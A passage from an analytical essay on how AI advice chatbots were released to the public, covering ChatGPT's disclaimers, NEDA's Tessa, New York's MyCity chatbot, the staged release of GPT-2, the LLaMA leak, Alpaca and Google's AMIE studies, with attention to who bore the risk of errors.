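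OpenAI's launch post suggests a more ordinary reason. OpenAI listed ChatGPT's faults there, including wordiness and the habit of "restating that it’s a language model trained by OpenAI". Sharma and colleagues looked for medical disclaimers by searching for phrases such as "I am an AI", so if OpenAI set out to remove a tiresome phrase, it may have removed many of those disclaimers too. This explanation would fit the timing, and it doesn't assume that OpenAI had become more confident in the model's medical answers or was trying to win trust.

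Later studies show that the models were still cautious in some ways. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 questions from real patients to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% recommended seeing a medical professional, at least if the symptoms got worse, and the recommendations became stronger as the cases became more urgent. The earlier study had deliberately left out such recommendations, so the two findings do not conflict. *Curbside Chatbots* found the same gap between referrals and disclaimers. Reis and colleagues recorded only the strongest advice in each answer, so their figures do not show how many answers also mentioned the model's limits.

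For a patient, "see a doctor today" is probably more useful than "I am not a doctor", because the patient can act on it. But it includes no warning that the rest of the answer may be wrong.

The results also depend on the task and the prompt. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested ten chatbots on low back pain, 82.8% of text answers had disclaimers but only 28% of answers about images did. ChatGPT 5 included one in all 25 of its text answers and in none of its answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, which tested questions about Kawasaki disease, GPT-4o's rate of cautionary statements ranged from 1.3% to around 70%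 depending on the style of the prompt. A single percentage for "medical disclaimers" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition and the prompt used.

More disclaimers would not necessarily help users identify bad answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* measured how often each model's answers to ten invented eye emergencies were potentially harmful and how often they included a disclaimer. For DeepSeek R1, disclaimers and potential harm were almost unrelated, so a patient who doubted only the answers with disclaimers would have been hardly any safer.

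### Who learned from the release and who carried the risk

Supporters of open release can argue that it taught OpenAI and the public faster than any closed test would have. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, said in Deccan Herald's *ChatGPT has a devastating sense of humour* that the company was monitoring use and misuse and quickly altering the system. Charlotin credits better models for the recent fall in court cases, and that improvement came partly from companies that had hundreds of millions of users to learn from.

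OpenAI said on the day it released ChatGPT that the system made things up, so it did not need a million users to discover this. Critics writing in Communications of the ACM pointed out that earlier models had made the same kinds of mistakes. As with Galactica, a closed test would have taught OpenAI less about how the public would use the system. For example, an experienced lawyer mistook ChatGPT for a search engine, though a trial with a few hundred professionals might have revealed that kind of misunderstanding too.

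The public learned more slowly than Willison had hoped. By Vaquill's count, the database has 4 US entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to mid-October. A famous scandal, with a penalty and worldwide press coverage, was not enough to stop others from making the same mistake. The increase does not show that lawyers became more careless, because far more of them were using AI in the later years and judges had learned to look for fake cases.

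The opposing view is that the label let OpenAI run what was in effect a product while users carried the risk. The subscription, the race with a competitor and the outcome of the Mata case support this. In Mata, the lawyers paid the penalty and Avianca's side spent time looking for decisions that did not exist. Pataranutaporn argued that a company that leaves users to judge its answers frees itself of the duty to give correct ones. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* similarly concludes that people use AI health information largely at their own risk, although what organizations owe their users is a separate legal question.

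This argument is weak for lawyers. Castel pointed out that existing rules already made them responsible for the accuracy of their filings, so they would have carried the risk whatever OpenAI called ChatGPT. The argument is much stronger for patients and people who represent themselves in court, who have less training and fewer ways to check an answer. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used chatbots to work through medical scenarios. Only 43% made the right decision about what to do next, such as whether to go to an emergency room. One of the researchers, Andrew Bean, said that people did not know what to tell the model. A warning to check the answer would not have solved that problem, which arose before the model answered.

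The case for open access is fairly good for the first weeks, when ChatGPT was free and nobody knew how people would use it. But it does not justify calling ChatGPT a "research preview", especially once OpenAI was selling subscriptions. The label described OpenAI's plans for the system and left users to work out what that meant for their own decisions. OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT just as open and told people plainly that it did not look up court cases and might invent them. That warning would have addressed Schwartz's misunderstanding, if he had read it.

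## Tessa and MyCity: advice chatbots on trusted organisations' websites

Two experimental chatbots reached the public through organisations whose advice people already relied on, unlike ChatGPT, which came from a technology company that few people would have consulted about law or medicine before 2022. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and withdrew it in 2023 after it recommended dieting. In October 2023, New York City opened the MyCity chatbot for business owners on its website. It gave landlords and employers advice that would have led them to break the law, and the city kept it online for more than two years.

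### The Tessa that researchers tested

Tessa grew out of university research. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes work on a rule-based chatbot, in which the program chooses among replies people have written in advance, for adult women at risk of an eating disorder. One of the researchers told NPR (2023) that the team knew AI "isn't ready for this population" and so had prepared every response.

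The chatbot taught Body Positive, a shortened version of an online programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy, in eight ten-minute conversations. The researchers tested it in a randomised trial with at-risk American women whose average age was 21. The course reduced their concerns about weight and shape, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, which covers a similar chatbot for teenagers. The evidence that it could prevent eating disorders was more tentative.

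Some of Tessa's replies were badly judged. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* quotes a user who wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" The article treats such replies as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based, and also quotes a description of its "proprietary AI algorithm". The description is better evidence, because a purely rule-based program could have given the same reply. If its script was written for users to list their good qualities, it would praise whatever they typed. But if people did write every reply, the researchers could read them all before any user did and make sure that none recommended a diet.

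### The Tessa that recommended a diet

In 2022 Cass, the company behind Tessa's software, gave the chatbot a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, as part of what Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". Tessa could then compose replies that nobody had written or read beforehand.

NEDA also changed how people came to use Tessa. In 2023 it was closing its telephone helpline, which a few employees and many volunteers had run, and it directed people to other resources, including the chatbot. Gizmodo described Tessa as the helpline's replacement and reported former staff's claim that NEDA had illegally fired them for forming a union. Tessa's designers had built a course for people at risk of an eating disorder, and Futurism notes that they had not meant it for anyone in crisis. People who contact an eating disorders helpline are more likely to be ill already.

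Sharon Maxwell, a body positivity activist, posted an account of a conversation in which Tessa gave advice on losing weight "safely and sustainably". Tessa told users to eat 1,000 fewer calories a day and to measure their fat with calipers, according to AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice*. The psychologist Alexis Conason said this could have made patients' symptoms worse. Other users reported that Tessa kept recommending dieting after they told it about their eating disorder, according to pslhub's *USA*. When Gizmodo tried "I hate my body" and "I want to be thin so badly", Tessa failed to respond to either.

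NEDA took Tessa down shortly before the helpline was due to close on 1 June. It had at first issued a statement dismissing Maxwell's claims, but deleted it once evidence supported them, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. The claims must have seemed impossible to NEDA's leaders if they believed that Tessa could only give prewritten replies.

The charity and the company disagree about who was responsible. Rauws told NPR that the change was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, replied that Cass had never told the charity about it and that NEDA "would not have approved" it. Both statements can be true, since a contract can include upgrades without requiring the supplier to announce each one. In that case, nobody at NEDA had a reason to ask whether the trial's results still applied.

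### What the trial could and could not cover

The trial had tested prewritten replies with women at risk. By 2023, NEDA's chatbot could write its own replies, and the people using it might already be ill. The name, the course and the charity were the same, so a visitor could not have noticed either change. Tessa's backers had stressed that it rested on "decades of research" and could not "go off the rails" as ChatGPT could. Both claims were reasonable for a chatbot with a fixed script, but they falsely reassured users about the new feature.

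After the upgrade, most conversations may still have gone as they did in the trial, and the course may still have helped the average user even if a few replies were dangerous.

Even a second trial might have missed those replies. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in a thousand led to dieting advice, and that 100 women each had eight conversations. The chance that none of the 800 conversations would produce such advice is 0.999 to the power of 800, or about 45%. A trial large enough to measure a benefit can therefore be too small to rule out a rare harm. Experts can read a fixed script in full, but to check generated replies they would need people to try to provoke bad advice, as Maxwell's followers and reporters did after her post, and to repeat the exercise whenever the software changed.

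A charity can at least require its supplier to announce changes and wait for approval. This would have given people familiar with the trial a chance to object to Tessa's new feature, though it would not have made the feature safe.

### New York City promises correct answers

New York's chatbot was part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's online services together. It launched with less evidence of testing than Tessa did. In 2025 the city gave auditors a one-page summary of a test from 2023, and the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found it too vague to show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers. Some business owners had tried the new website before the launch, but that tested how easy the site was to use and couldn't show whether its answers were right.

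In its announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office called the chatbot a pilot and said the site was "still in its beta phase", the stage when developers release software for testing before it is finished. But it also promised "actionable and trusted information" on subjects that included complying with regulations and avoiding fines.

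City officials made stronger claims at the launch event on 16 October 2023. Mayor Eric Adams said the chatbot would give people "the accurate and correct information", according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023). Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, promised "no more Googling, no more visiting multiple sites". A restaurant owner the city had invited to speak said she used the site every day and treated it "like a diary".

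Adams was confident because the chatbot drew on more than 2,000 of the city's own web pages instead of the whole internet, which he thought would keep misinformation out. In such a system, a program searches the approved pages for passages related to the question and sends them to a language model, which writes the answer. Restricting the sources helps, but the search can return the wrong passage, and the model can misinterpret a relevant one or add claims that it doesn't contain.

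Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, built a similar chatbot that correctly answered some of the housing questions the city's chatbot had got wrong. He told The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, that the city's errors were so basic that he guessed the documents had not loaded at all. Neither Microsoft, whose AI service ran the city's chatbot, nor City Hall explained the errors when Reuters asked (Allen, 2024, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*).

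### What The Markup asked

Five months after the launch, reporters tested the chatbot with questions that a landlord or shopkeeper might ask. The table gives examples from The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, published on 29 March 2024. The two examples on lockouts and rent came from Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, who tried the chatbot herself.

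| Subject | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who pay with housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept them | Landlords may not refuse them, except in some small buildings where the owner or the owner's family lives |
| Locking out a tenant | Legal | Illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Rent | No limit on what a landlord may charge | Limits apply to the many rent-stabilised homes |
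| A restaurant that refuses cash | Allowed | Illegal under a law of 2020 |
| Workers' tips | The employer may take a share | The employer may not, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Changes to staff schedules | No rules on telling workers | Rules exist |
| Funeral prices | A funeral home may conceal them | Federal rules forbid it |

Every wrong answer in the table favours the business over the tenant, worker or customer. A user who followed one could therefore have harmed somebody who had never seen the chatbot or its notices. The Markup found that the chatbot answered some basic legal questions wrongly, but did not report an overall error rate.

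The chatbot's answers also varied. It once told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten members of staff separately asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not. A correct answer in a test therefore did not guarantee that the next user would get one. The reporters found similar errors in other languages.

Andrew Rigie, who runs a trade group for restaurants and bars, had praised the new site in the city's announcement. By March a business owner had told him about wrong answers, and he had seen some himself. The Markup wrote that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false information.

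### How a trusted name can cancel a notice

Before the investigation, the MyCity chatbot's page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". A small note added that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". Another sentence suggested that users check its answers against the links it provided, although it often provided none.

Within days of the story, the city had strengthened the notice. The page now labelled the chatbot "a beta product" more prominently and told users to "always double-check its information" and not to use the answers "as legal or professional advice", as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports. The new notice was clearer because it told people what to do, but it also ruled out much of what the city had offered them, since a question about complying with regulations is usually a request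 for legal advice.

The chatbot contradicted the new notice. When a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." The city had apparently changed the text on the page without checking that the chatbot's answers matched. A user who checked the notice with the chatbot would have been misled.

The chatbot also kept giving wrong answers. Offenhartz (2024) reports in *New York City's AI chatbot* that it said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. Asked whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, it said yes and recommended telling the customers. Most people would see that this answer was absurd and look elsewhere. Its answer on the minimum wage was more likely to mislead, because it gave the previous year's figure of $15 an hour instead of $16.

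A city's name can weaken a beta notice. The notice means that the software is still in development, but the city's name shows who stands behind the answers, and a business owner may reasonably assume that a government knows its own laws and would not publish false versions of them. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's answer about New York's minimum wage can check the city's website, but MyCity users were already on that website and may have seen no need to check further.

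This explanation is an inference. The pages and speeches show that the city promised trustworthy answers while warning of errors, but nobody compared users who saw the chatbot under the city's name with users who saw it under another. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told Offenhartz that people give government "a different level of trust", but this is an expert's opinion about the public, not a measurement of MyCity's users. Kim said at a panel discussion in March 2024 that the chatbot had "garnered trust", but gave no data. Hannig and colleagues found higher trust in a German university's chatbot, which is consistent with this explanation, though the logo may not have caused it. Blanchard and colleagues study organisation-backed advisers more directly.

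The restaurant owners who complained to Rigie doubted the answers despite the city's name, which is evidence against the strongest version of the explanation. People who run a business may already know some of the rules. A person opening a first restaurant has more reason to ask and doesn't know as much to check the answer against.

With Tessa, the inference is drawn from a charity's name and a research record instead of a beta notice. People looking for help with an eating disorder could easily assume that NEDA would not offer them a tool that encouraged dieting. They would have been wrong, because Tessa gave such advice even though Thompson said it violated NEDA's policy.

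### The defence of a public test

Adams admitted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but refused to take it down. He said that new technology had to go into "the real environment to iron out the kinks" and that only fearful people would run away from it. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared its mistakes to the early errors of the online map service MapQuest. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called Adams's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

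Public testing can find failures that developers would not think of, as it did with Meta's BlenderBot 3. But Meta was testing open conversation, where nobody could list all the good replies in advance. New York already had its laws and a telephone service, 311, where most callers wanted information. City staff could have used these to write a few hundred common questions with correct answers, then checked the chatbot's answers against them before launch. This would very probably have found the errors about cash, tips and vouchers without exposing any tenants to them.

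The city also had the option of a narrower design. Los Angeles' chief information officer told Offenhartz that his city carefully selected the content for its chatbots and did not use large language models. Such chatbots can answer fewer questions, but staff can check their answers in advance, which was the advantage of Tessa's original script.

Kim's standard was stricter than the mayor's. At the March panel, after mentioning the dispute over an Air Canada chatbot's false refund advice, he said that government could not lose the public's trust "even one time". A public beta test cannot meet that standard, because it finds errors by letting the public encounter them.

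### A beta test that lasted 28 months

In the summer of 2024 the city upgraded the chatbot from version 3.5 to version 4.0 of the underlying OpenAI model, its technology chief told the City Council, as recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). Like Tessa's earlier good results, the bad results from The Markup's tests in March came from a version that was later changed, so they could not show how the upgraded version performed. By then about 19,000 people had put questions to the chatbot, according to citymeetings.nyc.

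In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover information from 311, although it was still in beta. The comptroller's auditors found that it remained inconsistent. When they asked twice whether a restaurant could leave its rubbish five feet beyond its property line, the chatbot first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change a reply. It also refused to answer ordinary questions about business licences and rubbish collection, saying it knew only about city government. Reporters had noticed earlier that the city seemed to have narrowed what the chatbot would answer, which may have prevented some false answers but also some useful ones.

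The city and the auditors disagreed about how well the chatbot worked. The auditors reported that 50 of the 70 people (71%) who rated an answer in July and August 2025 gave a thumbs-down. The city put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in those months, and 50 is about 2.3% of 2,200, so both figures could be based on the same clicks. Like the figures from BlenderBot 3's thumbs-down button, neither percentage is an error rate.

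The city also claimed accuracy of over 95%. The auditors objected that it had divided by the number of recorded question-and-answer pairs instead of the number of questions people asked. Dividing by questions asked, they calculated accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August. At about 1,100 questions a month, that would leave roughly 80 to 170 without an accurate answer. The auditors also doubted the underlying reports, which recorded no inconsistent responses in a month when the city was supposedly monitoring the chatbot for them.

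City officials told the auditors they had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta. A pilot normally has a limited group of users, an end date or a standard to meet before it expands. MyCity's pilot was open to everyone and grew to cover more subjects while the warning stayed in place. The "beta" label had become a permanent excuse for errors, much as OpenAI's "research preview" label stayed in use after it had stopped being accurate.

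By January 2026, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it, and the page asked them to "ask an NYC government question only". The click-through terms made the warning harder to miss, but the city published no comparison of what people did with the answers before and after the change.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the project that month. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had read the earlier investigation and suggested closing the chatbot to save money. It was offline by 4 February, and its page carried a notice that the "beta test has ended". VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot* reports that the page also directed visitors to the city's main website.

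## Restricted access: GPT-2, LLaMA and AMIE

New York opened MyCity to every business owner in the city before anyone had thoroughly checked its answers. A developer can avoid this by limiting access, as Google did with AI Test Kitchen. The main reasons to limit access are to stop misuse such as spam and propaganda, to find errors before the public does, and to prevent misreading, in which honest users mistake a prototype's output for something it isn't.

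Who should get access depends on the purpose of restricting it. To stop misuse, a developer has to keep out everyone with bad intentions, and a single leak can defeat the effort. To find errors, the developer needs people who will use the system in awkward and unexpected ways, including some whom a misuse policy would exclude. Misreading is less likely if users already understand the system or have someone beside them who can correct their misunderstandings.

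OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse. Meta limited its model LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023, mainly so that they could study it without a public release. Google has kept AMIE, which interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, inside studies where the company can look for errors and doctors can correct them.

### GPT-2: nine months in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced that OpenAI would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company released a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

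According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, so the plan to release GPT-2 in steps came after the decision to withhold it. OpenAI also gave selected research institutions access to the full model so they could study its risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model.

| Release in 2019 | Number of weights | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
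|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

Releasing the small versions of GPT-2 first let OpenAI decide at each step whether to release the next size. This mattered because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this plan.

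Neither did, and in November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also considered the rise in credibility from 6.72 to 6.91 small, which made it more willing to release the full model. This shows how a staged release can let developers use measurements of one version to decide whether to release the next.

The partners' other findings were less reassuring. According to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), OpenAI observed that people found the output convincing and that others could adapt the model for misuse through further training. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown the latter with extremist propaganda. OpenAI's program for detecting GPT-2's text caught about 95% of it, which the company thought was not good enough to rely on alone. OpenAI said it released the full model partly to help others build better detectors.

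It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of known misuse could mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was never very useful to propagandists, or that they used it without anyone noticing. By November other developers had released larger models, so holding back GPT-2 any longer would have done little to protect the public. OpenAI went ahead with its schedule partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

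Many researchers thought the precautions were excessive from the start. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics who worked on language. Some said the model was nothing special and did not deserve press coverage. Others said OpenAI had no reason to keep it private except to generate media hype.

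The accusation about motive is difficult to prove, and the partners' work on propaganda suggests that the concern about misuse had some basis. But the critics were right that withholding a model also affects how the public sees it. "Too dangerous to release" is a striking description of a program that predicts the next word, and most people who read it could not check it by trying the full model. Restricting access to prevent misuse can therefore make the public more likely to misunderstand the model.

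### LLaMA leaks after a week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, three months after closing the Galactica demo. Its largest version had 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented it as a way for researchers without large computing resources to study language models. Meta did not offer a public demo this time. Researchers had to apply for access, and Meta approved them case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use, according to AIwire (2023).

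On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a link to the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to The Verge, this was one week after Meta began taking requests for access. Copies spread quickly, and CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding the download link to Meta's GitHub page. One researcher compared the leaked files with those Meta had distributed and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

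Meta could check who applicants were before approving them, but it could not control what they did with the files. The risk of a leak grows with each approval. If 300 people receive a model and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that none of them will is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. AI Test Kitchen avoided this problem because the model stayed on Google's servers and Google could close a user's account.

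The restriction failed to keep LLaMA from the public. But it gave researchers a model they could examine closely, and the leak alone is not evidence that anyone was harmed. Shawn Presser, an engineer who had written instructions for downloading the model, told reporters that an unrestricted release would do more good than harm. Fortune (2023) reported that advocates of open research expected the leak to push developers to establish safeguards, while critics worried about manipulation by bad actors. Meta said it would not give up its open research practices.

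At first, the leak probably led few people to think that Meta was offering them an advice service, because they had to find the files on a message board and get them running at home. Stanford University soon made that misunderstanding more likely by building a web page with a text box.

### Alpaca puts LLaMA behind a text box

On 13 March, ten days after the leak, a Stanford team released *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They trained a version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights on 52,000 examples of instructions and suitable responses. In their early tests, the model behaved much like one of OpenAI's commercial models, and it cost less than $600 to reproduce. They also opened a public demo.

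According to Gizmodo, the Alpaca team warned that a demo could spread harmful content and make spam, fraud and disinformation easier, and it added a content filter and a watermark that could identify Alpaca's text. The team also acknowledged at launch that Alpaca made things up, including a wrong answer about the capital of Tanzania.

Stanford closed the demo on 21 March, eight days after the announcement, though The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) describes this as less than a week after the release. The researchers said they had mostly achieved their goal of making the research accessible, and cited "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters" as their reasons for closing the demo.

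AI Business' *That Was Fast* blamed hallucination in its headline. The team did not mention hallucination in its statement, and the problem is unlikely to have surprised the researchers, who had disclosed it at launch. They did not say what had got past the filters or whether they would have kept the demo open if it had been cheaper to run.

The training examples and code stayed online, so anyone who also had the leaked LLaMA weights could rebuild Alpaca for a few hundred dollars, without Stanford's filter. As with Galactica, closing the web page protected casual visitors more than it hindered deliberate misuse. Meta's restrictions had also failed to keep models built on LLaMA among specialists, since a single research group could make one available to the public.

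### AMIE: from actors to patients

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, interviews patients by text and produces a list of possible diagnoses. Google has tested it in increasingly realistic studies instead of releasing a public demo.

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained an early version of AMIE partly on simulated consultations. AMIE talked to an AI patient, used an AI critic's feedback to improve the conversation, and trained on the improved conversation. This let the researchers train it on far more illnesses than recorded consultations could have covered.

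They then gave trained actors 159 medical cases to play. Each actor had one text consultation with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, in random order and without being told which was which. Twenty physicians took part. Specialists who reviewed the results rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate.

This advantage seemed to come mainly from AMIE being better at interpreting what patients had said, rather than from asking better questions. When the researchers gave it the physicians' transcripts, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own interviews. But the physicians were not used to consulting by text, and the actors had prepared cases to work from, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or not realise that it matters.

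Google next tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on its conversations with patients who had booked urgent but non-emergency appointments between April and November 2025. AMIE interviewed them up to five days before the appointment and suggested diagnoses to discuss with their doctor.

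As a safeguard, clinic staff ruled out emergencies before patients typed anything, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Every participant gave written consent. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed the transcripts, then continued without changing the protocol.

A physician also watched every conversation live through a video call on which the patient shared their screen. The physician had to stop the chat if any of four things happened:

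- There was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else.
- The conversation caused the patient significant distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

After each chat, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. Unlike the notice on MyCity, this safeguard does not require the user to recognise a wrong answer.

Of the 114 patients who started, 100 completed the conversation and 98 went on to their appointment. The supervising physicians never stopped a chat. Brodeur and colleagues report that the physicians spoke up on three occasions: to rule out a possible emergency, to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming.

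The study has since appeared in *The Lancet*, as Schaekermann announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports from the published version that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. "Zero safety stops" is therefore accurate but narrow, since a doctor could correct a chat without stopping it.

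Like Tessa's trial, the study was too small to rule out rare dangers. Even if 3% of conversations needed to be stopped, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that none in a hundred did. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, 3% of which is about 44. No participant needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would send such a patient to hospital in time.

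The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful and less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients and needed a laptop or desktop computer. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study cannot show whether AMIE improved care, because it had no comparison group.

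AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Reviewers who did not know the source of each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but less practical and cost-effective. Patients and doctors never saw AMIE's plans, so the researchers could look for faults in them without affecting anyone's care.

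Doctors in the study also returned surveys about their use of the output in 60 appointments. In 16 of those cases, they had not had a chance to read the conversation beforehand. In the other 44, they found it helpful for preparing 75% of the time and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did 57% of the time. Preparation for about a quarter of the surveyed appointments therefore lacked the protection of a doctor checking the conversation for errors.

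### What Google restricted, and what it did not

The clinic version of AMIE used Google's general Gemini 2.5 models without extra medical training. Google added instructions, a way to track the patient's case, and a sequence of stages from taking a history to suggesting a diagnosis. The company has kept the code and instructions private, mainly because of the risks of "unmonitored use of AI systems in medical contexts".

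But Gemini was publicly available, so people outside the study could still ask it about a symptom without a physician watching or an appointment booked. Keeping AMIE private therefore did not keep its underlying medical knowledge from the public. Google restricted only a system that behaved like a doctor and a name associated with diagnosis, both of which could make people trust the answers more.

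The restriction is still sensible if the main worry is misreading. People may treat a diagnosis as more authoritative when it follows a thorough interview than when it comes from a general chatbot. But the restriction would do little to prevent misuse, since someone with technical skill could build a similar interviewer from the public models and the methods Google has described.

Google has kept widening its tests in steps. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a trial with the healthcare provider Included Health that would compare conversational AI with standard practice. By June, Google said it had launched the study. New abilities are still tested in simulations first. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), AMIE performed comparably to 21 physicians in managing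 illness over several simulated visits. In *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, Palepu (2026) describes simulated video consultations.

Restricted tests can be large. Google Research's *SymptomAI* randomly assigned 13,917 consenting people to one of five experimental agents that asked about their symptoms. With more than a hundred times as many participants as the Boston study had patients, it was much better suited to finding uncommon problems, but a physician could hardly have watched every conversation.

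In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a Gemini-based system that proposes scientific hypotheses, and invited research organisations to apply to a trusted-tester programme. Scientists are well placed to find errors in such a system because they can test a hypothesis in the laboratory before relying on it. This also makes them unrepresentative of the public, who might mistake a confidently stated hypothesis for a discovery.

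### Accurate models, confused users

Testing with experts can miss problems that arise only when ordinary people use a system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK, in which only 43% of responses gave the right next step.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. Participants then listed the conditions they had considered and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

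The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The groups did not differ reliably in their choice of what to do.

Much of the information disappeared in the conversation, as the figures for each model show.

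| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop between the two columns averages about 26 percentage points. Participants often left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also sometimes misinterpreted the information they received. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

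An even larger drop came between the conversations and participants' final answers. The models named a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, most of them wrong, and participants did little better than chance at picking the right ones. A general warning would not have helped them identify the correct suggestions.

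Common substitutes for human testing did not reveal the problem. Some models scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The simulated results also did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

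AMIE's 90% measures whether a relevant diagnosis appeared in its list after an interview, so the closest comparison is with the right-hand column of the table, not with the 34.5%. AMIE did better than the models in that column, perhaps because it asked more questions, offered longer lists and talked to people about their own symptoms. But the Boston study did not test whether patients left with the right diagnosis in mind. Those patients were due to see a doctor within five days, while a person using a chatbot at home may not be.

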